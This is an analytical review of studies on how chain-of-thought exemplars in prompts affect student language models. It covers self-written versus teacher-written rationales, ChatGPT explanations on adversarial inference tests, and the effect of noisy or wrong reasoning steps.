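Zhao and colleagues explain their results with the encoding specificity principle, which the psychologists Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson described in 1973. Under this principle, people remember something more easily when the context at recall matches the context in which they learned it.

If a language model's training data contained a passage C followed by a question x and its answer y, a prompt consisting of C and x should make y very likely, because the model has learned to continue exactly this text. The hypothesis extends this to similar text. It predicts that exemplars work best when their reasoning resembles the reasoning in the student's training data on the same subject, including its logic, phrasing and jargon.

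Zhao and colleagues assume that a student's explanations reflect the texts it learned from, but they don't compare the exemplars with any training data. If the assumption is right, the best rationale for a student S would be one that S itself was likely to write, a typical sample from S(r | xᵢ, yᵢ). This would explain why self-explanations did well and why a stronger teacher didn't help.

If the hypothesis is correct, students should also do better the more their teacher's explanations resemble their own, which can be tested with other teachers.

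### Measuring resemblance by shared words

To measure resemblance, Zhao and colleagues used ROUGE-L, a score for how many words two texts share in the same order. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts, allowing other words in between. If this sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the usual form of the score is

2L / (m + n)

The sentences "the drug lowers the patient's blood pressure" and "the drug quickly lowers blood pressure" share the sequence "the drug lowers blood pressure", which has 5 words. The sentences have 7 and 6 words, so their ROUGE-L score is 10/13, or 77%. The first sentence means nearly the same as "this medicine reduces arterial pressure", but they share only the word "pressure", so their score is 2/12, or 17%. ROUGE-L therefore measures similar wording much better than similar reasoning.

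The models' explanations overlapped with one another by 15% to 33%, but with the human ones by only 9% to 16%. For each student, Zhao and colleagues calculated the correlation between a teacher's overlap with the student and the student's accuracy. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means no linear relation. The correlation was 0.53 for Llama2-7B, 0.73 for GPT-3.5 and between 0.81 and 0.88 for the other three students.

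### Whether similarity is the cause

Each correlation is based on only six points, one for each source of rationales. One source was the student itself, with an overlap of 100%, and that point gives little evidence about whether resemblance matters among other teachers. Without it, the published figures give correlations of 0.30 for Llama2-7B, 0.92 for Llama2-13B, 0.66 for Mistral-7B, 0.80 for Phi3-mini and 0.58 for GPT-3.5. With five points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only Llama2-13B's does.

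Some individual results also go against the hypothesis. Human rationales had the lowest overlap with Llama2-7B's own, at 9.3%, but Llama2-7B did much better with them than with GPT-3.5's, which had an overlap of 15.2%. GPT-3.5 also did better with human rationales than with Mistral-7B's, even though Mistral-7B's overlapped twice as much with GPT-3.5's own.

Even a strong correlation could have another cause. Competent models may write similar explanations because they mention the same relevant facts, and those facts may be what helps the student. Llama2-7B fits this account. It was the weakest model, its explanations overlapped least with those of most other models, and three of the four other students did worst with them. Length is another possible cause. Two texts of very different lengths can't get a high ROUGE-L score, and human rationales varied more in length than GPT-3.5's.

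### Teach-Back

Zhao and colleagues therefore tried changing the teacher. In Teach-Back, named after the practice of asking patients to repeat medical advice in their own words, the student first explains 500 training questions that won't serve as exemplars. The teacher is fine-tuned on these explanations and then writes new rationales for the exemplars. The student's weights stay the same, but the user must be able to train the teacher. Zhao and colleagues did this with the three smallest models.

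| Teacher | Student | Before Teach-Back | After | With student's own rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | 40.8 | 43.6 | 44.2 |
| Llama2-7B | Phi3-mini | 49.1 | 57.3 | 57.1 |
| Llama2-7B | GPT-3.5 | 51.2 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Llama2-7B | 25.1 | 28.2 | 30.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Phi3-mini | 54.4 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-3.5 | 53.5 | 61.4 | 57.5 |
| Phi3-mini | Llama2-7B | 18.7 | 29.7 | 30.6 |
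| Phi3-mini | Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 43.2 | 44.2 |
| Phi3-mini | GPT-3.5 | 57.1 | 58.0 | 57.5 |

All nine pairings improved. (The paper reports a gain of 9.0 points for Phi3-mini teaching Llama2-7B, but the scores it gives differ by 11.) This experiment tests cause and effect more directly than the correlation does, because Zhao and colleagues changed the teacher while keeping the student and the task the same. They also fine-tuned each teacher on its own explanations, which raised its accuracy as its own student by only 0.1 to 0.6 points. The improvement therefore depended on whose explanations the teacher learned from, not just on extra training.

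However, fine-tuning can change the content of a teacher's explanations as well as their wording. Zhao and colleagues print the models' explanations for a question about which neurotransmitter to target in treating a patient who is sad, sleeps badly and keeps checking the door lock. The answer is serotonin. Before Teach-Back, Llama2-7B explained only why serotonin was right, while Mistral-7B also described what the other three options do. After learning from Mistral-7B, Llama2-7B also explained why each of the other options was less relevant. After learning from Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B stopped discussing the other options and added a sentence about common drugs that act on serotonin, as Llama2-7B had done. Ruling out wrong options is a method that could help a student whether or not the wording is familiar.

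When the student is the stronger model, Teach-Back is also ordinary fine-tuning distillation, because the weaker teacher learns from the stronger student. Llama2-7B may have written better explanations after learning from GPT-3.5 because it picked up medical knowledge. This is less likely in the three pairings where the teacher learned from a weaker model, so their gains of 2.5, 3.1 and 11 points are the best evidence for the hypothesis. But Llama2-7B was the student in two of these pairings, and its scores had been so low that a more familiar format could account for much of the gain.

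Teach-Back's results also don't fit the simple hypothesis that only resemblance to the student's own explanations matters. Under that hypothesis, the student's own explanations should help it most, but those from five of the nine retrained teachers helped more. GPT-3.5 scored 61.4% with explanations from the retrained Mistral-7B, compared with 57.5% with its own explanations and 59.6% when it wrote five versions of each. The retrained teacher may have combined two models' knowledge, or some of these differences may be noise.

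The paper doesn't report whether the explanations overlapped more with the student's after Teach-Back, which would be the natural first check. A better test of wording would be to rewrite the same explanations in the student's style and in another model's, keeping the facts and steps unchanged. If the student did better with its own style, familiarity would be the likely cause.

### What higher confidence means

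Self-explanations made the student more confident and slightly more accurate. Zhao and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 a question and an explanation of its answer, then measured the probability the model assigned to that answer. The average was 99.96% after the model's own explanation and 89.05% after a human one. The gap is unsurprising, since the model had written its explanation to support that answer.

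On new questions too, the model was more confident in its answers after self-written exemplars than after human-written ones. Zhao and colleagues say its confidence also became a better guide to whether it was right. That would make the student more predictable, but higher confidence alone is no improvement in a student that gets about four in ten medical questions wrong.

### Self-written exemplars on newer models

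Later experiments mostly use mathematics, where results may differ from those in medicine. The closest to a repeat of the grid is *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used up to 128 exemplars. Llama 3.1 (8B) did better with its own rationales than with those of the larger Qwen 2.5 (14B), and Qwen3-8B did better with its own than with Qwen3-14B's. Both students also did better with their own rationales than with those that came with the dataset, even though some of their own led to wrong answers. The teachers were only moderately stronger than their students, so we can't infer from these results how a frontier model would have done as the teacher.

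Chung and colleagues attribute this to how easily the student can follow an exemplar. They borrow from educational psychology the idea that learners benefit most from material just beyond what they can do alone. If so, stronger students should need self-written rationales less, because they can follow those written by other models or people. Qwen3-14B gained less than Qwen3-8B from using self-written rationales instead of the dataset's. The medical results fit this too. With GPT-3.5's rationales instead of their own, Llama2-7B scored 12.5 points lower and Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B each scored 1.1 points lower, while Phi3-mini, the strongest of the four, scored slightly higher.

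Experiments by Chung and colleagues also suggest that a model learns less from a few exemplars than their content implies. On geometry problems, they replaced every rationale in the prompt with a copy of the first one, so that most no longer matched their questions. With 16 exemplars, Qwen3-8B's score was unchanged and Qwen3-14B's rose by less than a point. With 128, the scores fell by 1.3 and 2.5 points, respectively. If five medical exemplars work similarly, the student may have learned mainly what kind of answer to write. That would also help explain why GPT-3.5 did almost as well with explanations of wrong answers.

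Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, found little benefit from self-written exemplars. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, each invented a related maths problem and solved it. When the solved problem was used as an exemplar in a fresh prompt, accuracy was on average 1.2 points higher than with no exemplar. When the model invented the problem and answered the real question in a single prompt, accuracy rose by 5.0 points. The benefit seemed to come from writing the example immediately before answering, which a stored exemplar can't reproduce.

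This is weaker evidence against Self-Explain than it looks, because the models made up both the questions and the solutions, and nobody checked the answers. The scores are also strangely low. GPT-4o got only 33% of the MATH problems right without exemplars, compared with 88% on a smaller selection in the learning-by-teaching experiment described earlier, so something in the prompts or the scoring probably lowered its score.

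Whether a student should write its own rationales also depends on the task. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared human rationales with ones that Llama-3-8B wrote itself, keeping only those with a correct answer. The model did better with its own rationales on all five sets of maths problems, by 1.6 to 5.2 points, and worse on all four sets of other reasoning tasks. On questions about dates, it scored 73.2% with human rationales, 70.8% when reasoning step by step with no exemplars, and 53.6% with its own rationales. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that correct exemplars can also do harm when their questions are phrased differently from the new ones.

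Ye and colleagues blame the poor results on rationales that reach the right answer without a sound method. To find them, they had a model turn each rationale into a short program, then ran the program with the details of a similar problem and checked its answer. Using only the rationales that passed raised accuracy on the four non-maths sets by 3 to 6 points over exemplars of the same format that had passed only the answer check. Llama-3-8B wrote the rationales in both cases, so familiar wording can't explain the difference. On the questions about dates, accuracy with the stricter selection was still only 62.8%, about 10 points lower than with the human rationales.

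## ChatGPT's explanations and adversarial tests of sentence understanding

The experiments so far measured accuracy on questions much like the exemplars. A student model can do well on these by relying on superficial patterns that fail on other kinds of questions. Researchers have studied this problem closely in natural language inference, the task of working out what one sentence implies about another.

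A model reads a premise, such as "None of them supported her", and a hypothesis, such as "One of them supported her", then chooses one of three labels. Here the right label is contradiction, because the two sentences can't both be true. The hypothesis "Some of them did not support her" would get the label entailment, because it follows from the premise. "She lost the vote" would be neutral, since the premise leaves it open. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) points out that question answering, summarisation and fact-checking all involve judgements like these.

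An adversarial test set consists of questions on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that two sentences agree if they share most of their words. The sentences about support differ in a single word, so a model using this shortcut would choose entailment. Other test sets use misspellings, added nonsense phrases or unusual negations, and some contain questions that people wrote to fool existing models. A good score shows that a model avoids the shortcuts its testers thought of. *Learning What to Fail On* warns that adversarial sets are expensive to make and still miss many kinds of failure.

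### Early results with human explanations

The first attempts to use explanations for this task were discouraging. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) gave the model 32 exemplars per prompt from e-SNLI, a large collection of ordinary sentence pairs with human-written explanations for every label. They tested prompts with the explanation before the answer and prompts with it after. The table shows percent accuracy.

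| Student | No explanations | Explanation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (175B) | 44.0 | 39.3 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | 43.3 | 40.4 | 48.7 |
| text-davinci-001 | 56.8 | 41.8 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

Only the strongest model benefited from explaining first, while text-davinci-001, an early InstructGPT model, lost 15 points. Ye and Durrett suggest that the large gains in other work came from tasks that resemble running a program, where each step follows a rule, such as adding numbers.

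The student models' explanations were often wrong too. In one test, a short text listed facts such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and the question was who hangs out with a student. When text-davinci-001 explained before answering, its explanation agreed with the text only 73% of the time and supported its own answer only 65% of the time.

In the answer-first format, a false explanation usually came with a wrong answer, so Ye and Durrett went through the model's five most likely answers and took the first one whose explanation matched the text. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. A simple program could do the matching because the puzzles used fixed sentence patterns, which real questions rarely do.

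### Three sources of explanations

In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked whether explanations help on adversarial questions, and whether ChatGPT could write them. Seven of their eight adversarial datasets test natural language inference. The eighth, PAWS, tests whether a model can tell if two questions with nearly the same words mean the same thing.

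Each prompt had eight exemplars, and He and colleagues repeated every experiment with four different sets of eight. Most of the exemplars were ordinary pairs, so the student had to cope with adversarial questions after seeing only straightforward ones. The explanations came from three sources:

- People wrote them.
- ChatGPT wrote them after seeing only the pair, the correct label and an instruction to give a "concise and precise" reason.
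- ChatGPT wrote them after seeing the same instruction and a few human explanations, one for each possible label.

One of the human explanations was for a child doing a skateboard trick, paired with a child eating lunch in a cafeteria. It says that the child can't do both at the same time. If s is the instruction and h₁ to hₘ are the human-explained examples, the two requests to the teacher are

rᵢ ~ T(r | s, xᵢ, yᵢ)

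rᵢ ~ T(r | s, h₁, …, hₘ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

with m = 3 for natural language inference and m = 2 for paraphrases. The second request therefore needs very little human writing.

The next table shows each student's average accuracy on 12 test sets. Two are ordinary, and the other ten come from the eight adversarial datasets, because the three parts of one dataset, ANLI, are counted separately.

| Student | No explanations | Human | ChatGPT, no human examples | ChatGPT, with human examples |
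|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.3 | 53.5 | 46.4 | 57.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | 59.8 | 59.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| Vicuna-30B | 61.4 | 59.8 | 58.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama2-70B | 60.3 | 57.7 | 48.1 | 63.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 69.7 |

The effect of ChatGPT's explanations on Llama2-70B depended on how He and colleagues prompted ChatGPT. Llama2-70B scored 12 points lower with the explanations than without them when ChatGPT had been given no human examples, and 3 points higher when ChatGPT had been given some. Human explanations improved the scores of only two of the five models prompted with them.

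When the teacher had human examples, all five students improved by 3 to 7 points. On the adversarial sets, the gains were 4 to 9 points. The largest gains were on PISP, a set of pairs in which common word patterns point to the wrong label. Mistral-7B's accuracy on PISP rose from 23.0%, worse than guessing among three labels, to 47.6%. But three students each got about 3 points worse at recognising ordinary paraphrases.

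Explanations also made it less important for the exemplars to resemble the test. On the first part of ANLI, GPT-3.5 without explanations scored 62.4% with exemplars from ANLI's own training data and 52.6% with exemplars from e-SNLI. With ChatGPT's explanations, the scores were 68.5% and 65.0%, so the gap shrank from about 10 points to 3.5.

GPT-3.5 gained the most from ChatGPT's explanations, which were its own, since it is the model behind ChatGPT. Vicuna did better with other models' explanations than with its own. On the natural language inference tests, it averaged 60.3% with its own explanations, 62.1% with Llama2's and 63.5% with ChatGPT's. Most of its benefit from ChatGPT's explanations came from HANS, a test of word overlap, where it scored 74.5% instead of 55.5%. Unlike in the medical experiments, then, using a stronger model's explanations did make a difference, though the size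 of the gain varied between tests.

### Long explanations and short ones

He et al. think the explanations ChatGPT wrote without human examples did harm because they were too long. They found that the longer explanations contained inconsistencies, which led to wrong labels. The instruction was already to give a concise reason, so the three short human explanations apparently conveyed the intended length better than the instruction alone.

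To test this, they asked ChatGPT for shorter explanations, still without human examples. The new ones averaged 27 tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Student | No human examples | No human examples, short | With human examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46.4 | 56.2 | 57.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1 | 62.3 | 65.5 |
| Vicuna-30B | 58.8 | 63.4 | 62.1 or 65.4 |

Two tables in the paper give different figures for Vicuna in the same condition. The higher one, 65.4%, agrees with the scores on the individual tests. The lower one, 62.1%, equals Vicuna's average with Llama2's explanations, so it may be a copying error. If the lower figure were correct, the short explanations would be Vicuna's best option instead of its second best.

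If 65.4% is right, asking for brevity recovered over 90% of the gap for Mistral, about 70% for Vicuna and just under 60% for Zephyr. So length was a large part of the problem, but the human examples probably helped in other ways too. He et al. did not report this test for Llama2-70B, which had lost the most.

Short explanations can also lower a model's score. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) tested a later version of Mistral-7B on 168 ordinary pairs from e-SNLI, with six exemplars. The model scored 67.9% without explanations, 60.9% with human ones, 53.5% with those of GPT-4o-mini and 47.2% with those of o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. The two teachers' explanations averaged only 23 and 27 words. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B also did worse with o3-mini's explanations, falling from 73.5% to 43.5%.

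The request to the teacher may again be the cause. Dhaini and colleagues asked for one sentence connecting the premise to the hypothesis and told the teacher not to hint at the label, whereas He and colleagues asked why the label was right. An explanation that stops before the conclusion may not show a student how to reach it. Dhaini and colleagues did not test this, and it can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4o-mini's explanations raised Llama-3.1-8B from 66.0% to 74.2%. On a sarcasm-recognition test, where the teacher could state its conclusion, GPT-4o-mini's explanations raised Mistral-7B from 46.4% to 75.1%.

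Across their six tasks, Dhaini and colleagues saw no clear relationship between an explanation's length and its usefulness. But some tasks need more detail. In *ThinkLog* (2026), a model writes log statements, the lines of code that record what a program is doing. The log messages became clearly less accurate when the reasoning in the model's examples was limited to 50 tokens. An explanation of 27 tokens suits a judgement about two sentences but may be far too short for other tasks.

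### Why good-looking explanations can fail

Before the main experiments, four members of He and colleagues' team rated the quality of 200 explanations, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three of the four preferred ChatGPT's explanations, and He and colleagues took this as a reason to expect them to work better in prompts too.

The raters saw ChatGPT explanations written with human examples and others written without them. Those written with examples worked better than human explanations for every student model, while those written without them worked worse for four of the five and about equally well for GPT-3.5. The published ratings don't separate the two kinds, so it is unclear whether the raters noticed any difference.

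*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) finds that correctness, plausibility and completeness are among the best predictors of which model-written rationale people prefer. A small student model also needs explanations it can imitate, and a long one can be hard to imitate even if it has all three qualities.

Human explanations had a different weakness. Using ROUGE-L on a whole test set about negation, He et al. found that students copied more of the input after human exemplars than after ChatGPT's. After human explanations, Zephyr wrote of the pair about support, "If none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her," which rearranges the two sentences without comparing them. After ChatGPT's explanations, it wrote that the hypothesis contradicts the premise. Many e-SNLI explanations follow the pattern "X, so Y", and a student may learn only the pattern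 without the unstated step that a person would see.

This is another reason to choose exemplars by the student's results, as Reprompting does. In *Explanation Selection Using Unlabeled Data for Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Ye and Durrett (2023) improved on crowdworkers' explanations in four reasoning tasks by generating alternatives and searching for the combination that performed best. If the student will be given misleading questions, the test used to choose exemplars should include some, because a prompt that does well on ordinary questions may do badly on misleading ones.

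### Explanations attached to the wrong examples

He et al. used GPT-3.5 to test whether explanations help simply by adding relevant text or by getting the student to write more. They shuffled ChatGPT's explanations among the exemplars, so that the prompt contained the same sentences but each explanation was next to the wrong pair. Accuracy fell well below the level without any explanations. Unrelated human explanations had a similar effect.

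Dhaini and colleagues found the same on e-SNLI. Averaged over four students, shuffling lowered accuracy by 16 points with GPT-4o-mini's explanations, 13 with o3-mini's, 11 with human ones and 5 with the students' own. The effect was often smaller on other tasks, and shuffled self-explanations raised accuracy by 6 points on the sarcasm test.

These results contrast with the geometry experiment by Chung and colleagues, in which copying one rationale into all 16 exemplars made almost no difference. This is probably because a solution to a different geometry problem still shows how to lay out a proof or calculation. In natural language inference, a misplaced explanation may support the label "contradiction" directly above the label "entailment", which teaches the student that explanations and labels are unrelated. Shuffled explanations are also much easier to notice than a few false steps in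 a rationale that otherwise fits its question.

### Similar examples or explained examples

He and colleagues also compared ChatGPT's explanations with three methods of retrieving similar exemplars from the training data for each new question. The first selects pairs with similar meaning, and the second, BM25, selects pairs with the same keywords. The third, Set-BSR, selects a varied set that covers as much of the new question as possible. The table gives accuracy on SNLI (the ordinary dataset that e-SNLI extends) and average accuracy on the seven adversarial inference datasets.

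| Exemplars | Zephyr, ordinary | Zephyr, adversarial | GPT-3.5, ordinary | GPT-3.5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no explanations | 67.1 | 57.2 | 71.9 | 61.4 |
| Fixed, explained by ChatGPT | 74.2 | 63.7 | 75.5 | 69.8 |
| Similar meaning | 77.0 | 55.6 | 75.0 | 58.1 |
| Same keywords | 70.1 | 53.7 | 71.4 | 56.0 |
| Set-BSR | 79.9 | 59.7 | 77.4 | 59.5 |

Retrieval mostly helped on ordinary questions, where Set-BSR gave both students their best scores. On adversarial questions, retrieval lowered accuracy in five of six cases, probably because these questions resemble ordinary ones on the surface but have different answers. A search for the pair about support would probably find pairs with nearly identical wording, many of them labeled entailment.

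The comparison doesn't show that explanations are better than retrieval in general, because the retrieved examples came without explanations. He et al. didn't test retrieved examples with explanations because they considered it too expensive to have ChatGPT explain the whole training collection.

The advantage was also smaller for newer models. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) repeated the comparison with Set-BSR on eight adversarial test sets. GPT-4o averaged 72.3% with fixed exemplars, 73.4% with retrieved ones and 74.5% with fixed exemplars that it had explained itself. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the averages were 70.3%, 71.8% and 72.7%. Retrieval no longer lowered the average, and explanations raised it only about one percentage point more than retrieval did.

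### Arguing for every label

Honda and Oka's main proposal was to explain the wrong labels as well as the right one. For each example, the teacher writes an explanation for every label ℓ as if it were correct:

rᵢ,ℓ ~ T(r | s, h₁, …, hₘ, xᵢ, y = ℓ)

The exemplar shows all these explanations and then the correct label, with an instruction to choose the label with the most valid reasoning. In one exemplar, the premise is that a press association's members consist of more than 300 publications and other media groups, and the hypothesis is that it has over 300 members. The argument for entailment, the correct label, is that these are its members. The argument for neutral is that the premise gives no exact number, and the argument for contradiction is that publications aren't individual people. Given a new pair, the student writes its own three arguments before choosing a label.

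GPT-4o wrote the explanations for all five students. The table shows average accuracy on the eight adversarial and two ordinary test sets for prompts with no explanations, with an explanation for the correct label, and with an explanation for every label.

| Student | Adversarial: none | One | Every label | Ordinary: none | One | Every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 74.5 | 77.2 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 84.6 |
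| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.4 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 86.4 | 84.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7 | 71.4 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| Phi-4 | 70.3 | 72.7 | 74.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 58.9 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 | 69.9 | 70.1 |

Every student did best on adversarial questions when it considered all the labels, but DeepSeek-R1-8B, the weakest, gained little over a single explanation. Honda and Oka conclude that the method needs a student with strong reasoning ability. Four of the five students also did worse on ordinary questions, and Phi-4 lost almost 10 points compared with single explanations. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the student will get misleading questions. The method also costs more. With GPT-4o, it cost about $0.0043 per question, compared with $0.0017 for single explanations and $0.0009 for none.

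In one example, having to argue for each label corrected GPT-4o's answer. The premise describes an equation in astrophysics named after Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, and the hypothesis is that Chandrasekhar was a very influential scientist. With single explanations, GPT-4o chose neutral because the text doesn't describe his influence. When it argued for each label, it reasoned that influential people have equations named after them and chose entailment, the correct label. This method also sometimes led it to infer too much. For example, it concluded that a film was not in English because the film had won an award for foreign-language films. The inference is sensible but didn't match the official label.

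Honda and Oka also tested whether GPT-4o needed explained exemplars. On the three parts of ANLI, it averaged 64.4% with plain exemplars. Adding the instruction "Let's think step by step" raised this to 68.8%, slightly more than the 68.2% it reached with single explanations. Exemplars with an argument for every label raised it to 70.9%. Telling it to explore why each label could be correct gave only 68.5%, because it often wrote ordinary step-by-step reasoning instead.

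## What wrong or irrelevant steps in an example do to the student

A few false or irrelevant steps are easy to miss in a rationale that reaches the right answer. Zhou and colleagues used their NoRa ("noisy rationales") benchmark to measure how much harm such steps do. Accuracy fell sharply in some of their tests, but in other experiments students did almost as well with exemplars whose reasoning was wrong throughout.

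### How NoRa adds bad steps

NoRa has 26,391 questions in five sets. Two sets are addition problems, one in base 9 and one in base 11. In another two, the student translates commands such as "walk right twice" into a sequence of actions, and one of these sets requires longer sequences than any in the prompt's examples. The fifth set is about family relationships, such as what to call someone's husband's son's son.

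Zhou and colleagues took correct rationales and had GPT-4 write extra steps for them. Irrelevant steps are true but useless, such as a note that Earth has five oceans after a calculation that ends in the digit 5. False steps are on topic but wrong, such as a statement that a grandson's mother is a grandfather. The researchers kept the question, the answer and all the original steps.

If a correct rationale has the steps t₁ to tₖ, the noisy version is

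(t₁, n₁, t₂, n₂, …, tₖ, nₖ)

where each n is an extra step or nothing. The noise ratio ε sets the number of extra steps, which is ε × k, rounded. Zhou and colleagues used ratios of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, so a base-9 rationale with eight steps gained two, four or six more. With two false steps, in italics, the rationale for 86 + 57 from the first section looks roughly like this:

> Base 9 has the digits 0 to 8. In the right-hand column, 6 + 7 = 13 in base 10. *13 + 8 = 21.* Thirteen is one nine plus 4, so we write 4 and carry 1. In the next column, 8 + 5 + 1 = 14 in base 10, which is one nine plus 5, so we write 5 and carry 1. *5 + 9 = 14.* The last carry becomes the leading digit, so the answer is 154.

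Both inserted sums are right in base 10 but wrong in base 9, where 13 + 8 makes 22 and the digit 9 doesn't exist. No later step uses them, so a student could safely ignore them. But they also encourage the mistake a student is already most likely to make, calculating in base 10.

### Accuracy with noisy exemplars

The main tests used GPT-3.5 with three exemplars. The table shows percent accuracy, where "few" means a noise ratio of 0.3 and "many" means 0.8.

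| Task | No exemplars | Clean | Few irrelevant | Many irrelevant | Few false | Many false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 9 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 39.3 | 26.6 | 23.2 | 6.0 |
| Base 11 | 5.5 | 23.9 | 19.1 | 10.7 | 14.0 | 3.6 |
| Commands | 8.8 | 32.7 | 28.1 | 23.0 | 29.1 | 22.7 |
| Longer commands | 0.0 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Family relationships | 40.0 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 41.4 | 36.7 | 28.3 |

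False steps in the examples hurt performance far more than irrelevant ones on arithmetic and family relationships, but the two did about equal harm on commands. When the examples contained many false steps, GPT-3.5 did slightly worse on both kinds of arithmetic than with no examples, and almost 12 points worse on family relationships.

On base-9 problems, one irrelevant step per exemplar made no difference, while one false step lowered accuracy from 46.4% to 34.8%. Irrelevant steps did less harm when they were closer to the subject. Accuracy was 33.0% with many true but unhelpful remarks about how base 9 works, compared with 26.6% with general trivia. A teacher model that digresses is more likely to explain a term than to state unrelated facts, so the figures for trivia may overstate the usual harm.

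Adding exemplars helped only if they weren't too noisy. Going from one to five clean exemplars raised base-9 accuracy from about 25% to 50%. When each exemplar had six false steps, one exemplar was still better than none, but going from one to five lowered accuracy from 11.3% to 5.7%.

A stronger student was not safer, because a student that learns more from exemplars has more accuracy to lose when they are wrong. Google's Gemini-Pro scored 88.0% in base 9 with clean exemplars and 21.2% when each exemplar had four false steps. Llama2-70B's score barely changed, but only because it had learned almost nothing from the clean exemplars and scored 4.9% with them.

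### Why voting doesn't help

Self-consistency, or majority voting, did little to offset many false steps in the exemplars. With five answers per question, it raised GPT-3.5's base-9 accuracy from 46.4% to 61.5% when the exemplars were clean. With many false steps, it reached only 7.5%, and in base 11 it did slightly worse than a single answer.

A vote removes errors that differ between attempts, so it usually finds the right answer if that answer is more common than any particular wrong one. But all five attempts use the same prompt, and its false steps can lead them to the same wrong answer, which the vote then selects. Reducing the randomness of the model's output had a similar effect. At the lowest setting, accuracy rose to 61.0% with clean examples but stayed at 5.0% with many false steps.

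Asking GPT-3.5 to review and revise its own answers was no better. Base-9 accuracy fell to 24.3% with clean exemplars and rose only to 12.3% when the exemplars contained many false steps.

Another method, self-denoising, hides parts of each exemplar and has the model fill them in. It did well on family relationships because GPT-3.5, when given exemplars with false steps, often deleted the whole rationale and left only the answer, such as "niece". Combined with voting, the method scored between 53.7% and 58.3%, compared with 52.0% for voting with clean rationales. The student seems not to have needed the rationales for this task.

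### What a check on the final answer misses

Every NoRa exemplar ends with the right answer, so a filter that keeps rationales with correct answers would accept all of them, including the ones that lowered base-9 accuracy from 46.4% to 6.0%. Reprompting applies this kind of filter to ChatGPT's first solutions, although its later rounds also test how well solutions work as exemplars.

Zhao and colleagues' filter, which feeds each rationale back to the model that wrote it, isn't enough either if the rationale states the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave two small models corrupted reasoning followed by a line with the correct answer. They answered correctly 95% and 98.7% of the time, almost as often as with correct reasoning. When the reasoning was correct but the answer line was wrong, accuracy was only 40% and 35%. The models mostly followed the answer line, so passing the filter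 is weak evidence that the steps before that line are correct.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models rewarded during training for correct final answers often earned the reward without learning to ignore irrelevant material in their prompts. Adding a reward for picking out the useful information made them more robust.

Testing the finished prompt on a student would expose the worst NoRa exemplars, because a 40-point drop is obvious even on 20 questions. A few irrelevant remarks lower the score by only 7 points in base 9, which is less than the typical error of a test that small. A low score also doesn't identify the faulty step, so someone still has to read the rationales.

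NoRa's rationales are probably worse than a good teacher's would be. At the highest noise level, 6 of 14 steps in a base-9 rationale are false, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that artificial noise may not match what occurs in practice. They also insert the false steps without regard to which errors a teacher would be likely to make, whereas a biased teacher might repeat the same error in every rationale.

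Models can write bad rationales and still give the right answer. Zhou and colleagues show an example from a question about which helium-filled rubber toy would make a child happy. The model wrote that a child who learns to play with the toy will eat cake, and that a child who eats cake will become an adult. It then correctly chose the balloon.

### Experiments in which wrong reasoning did little harm

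Zhao and colleagues deliberately gave GPT-3.5 wrong answers to explain, then used those answers and explanations as exemplars for the same model. The table compares these explanations with explanations of right answers. The comparison uses the version of the method that asks for five explanations at a time.

| Exemplars | MedMCQA | MedQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rationales | 51.7 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
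| With explanations of right answers | 56.6 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| With explanations of wrong answers | 56.0 | 59.4 | 59.1 |

The differences between right and wrong answers are small enough to be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the example questions may not need correct labels, and they suspect that an explanation's phrasing matters more than its correctness.

The StrategyQA result is the most striking because every question is answered yes or no. A wrong answer is always the opposite of the right one, so the five exemplars consistently reversed the right answer. A student that had learned this pattern would have scored well below 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 59.1%, so it evidently didn't learn the relation between questions and answers from the exemplars.

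Zhao and colleagues didn't count the errors in the explanations, which may still have been mostly true. A model asked to justify the wrong drug may correctly describe what the drug does and go wrong only in recommending it.

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) changed the reasoning more thoroughly. They rewrote the rationales of Wei and colleagues' eight arithmetic exemplars by hand so that the steps no longer justified the answer. In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid rationale adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 10 to 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

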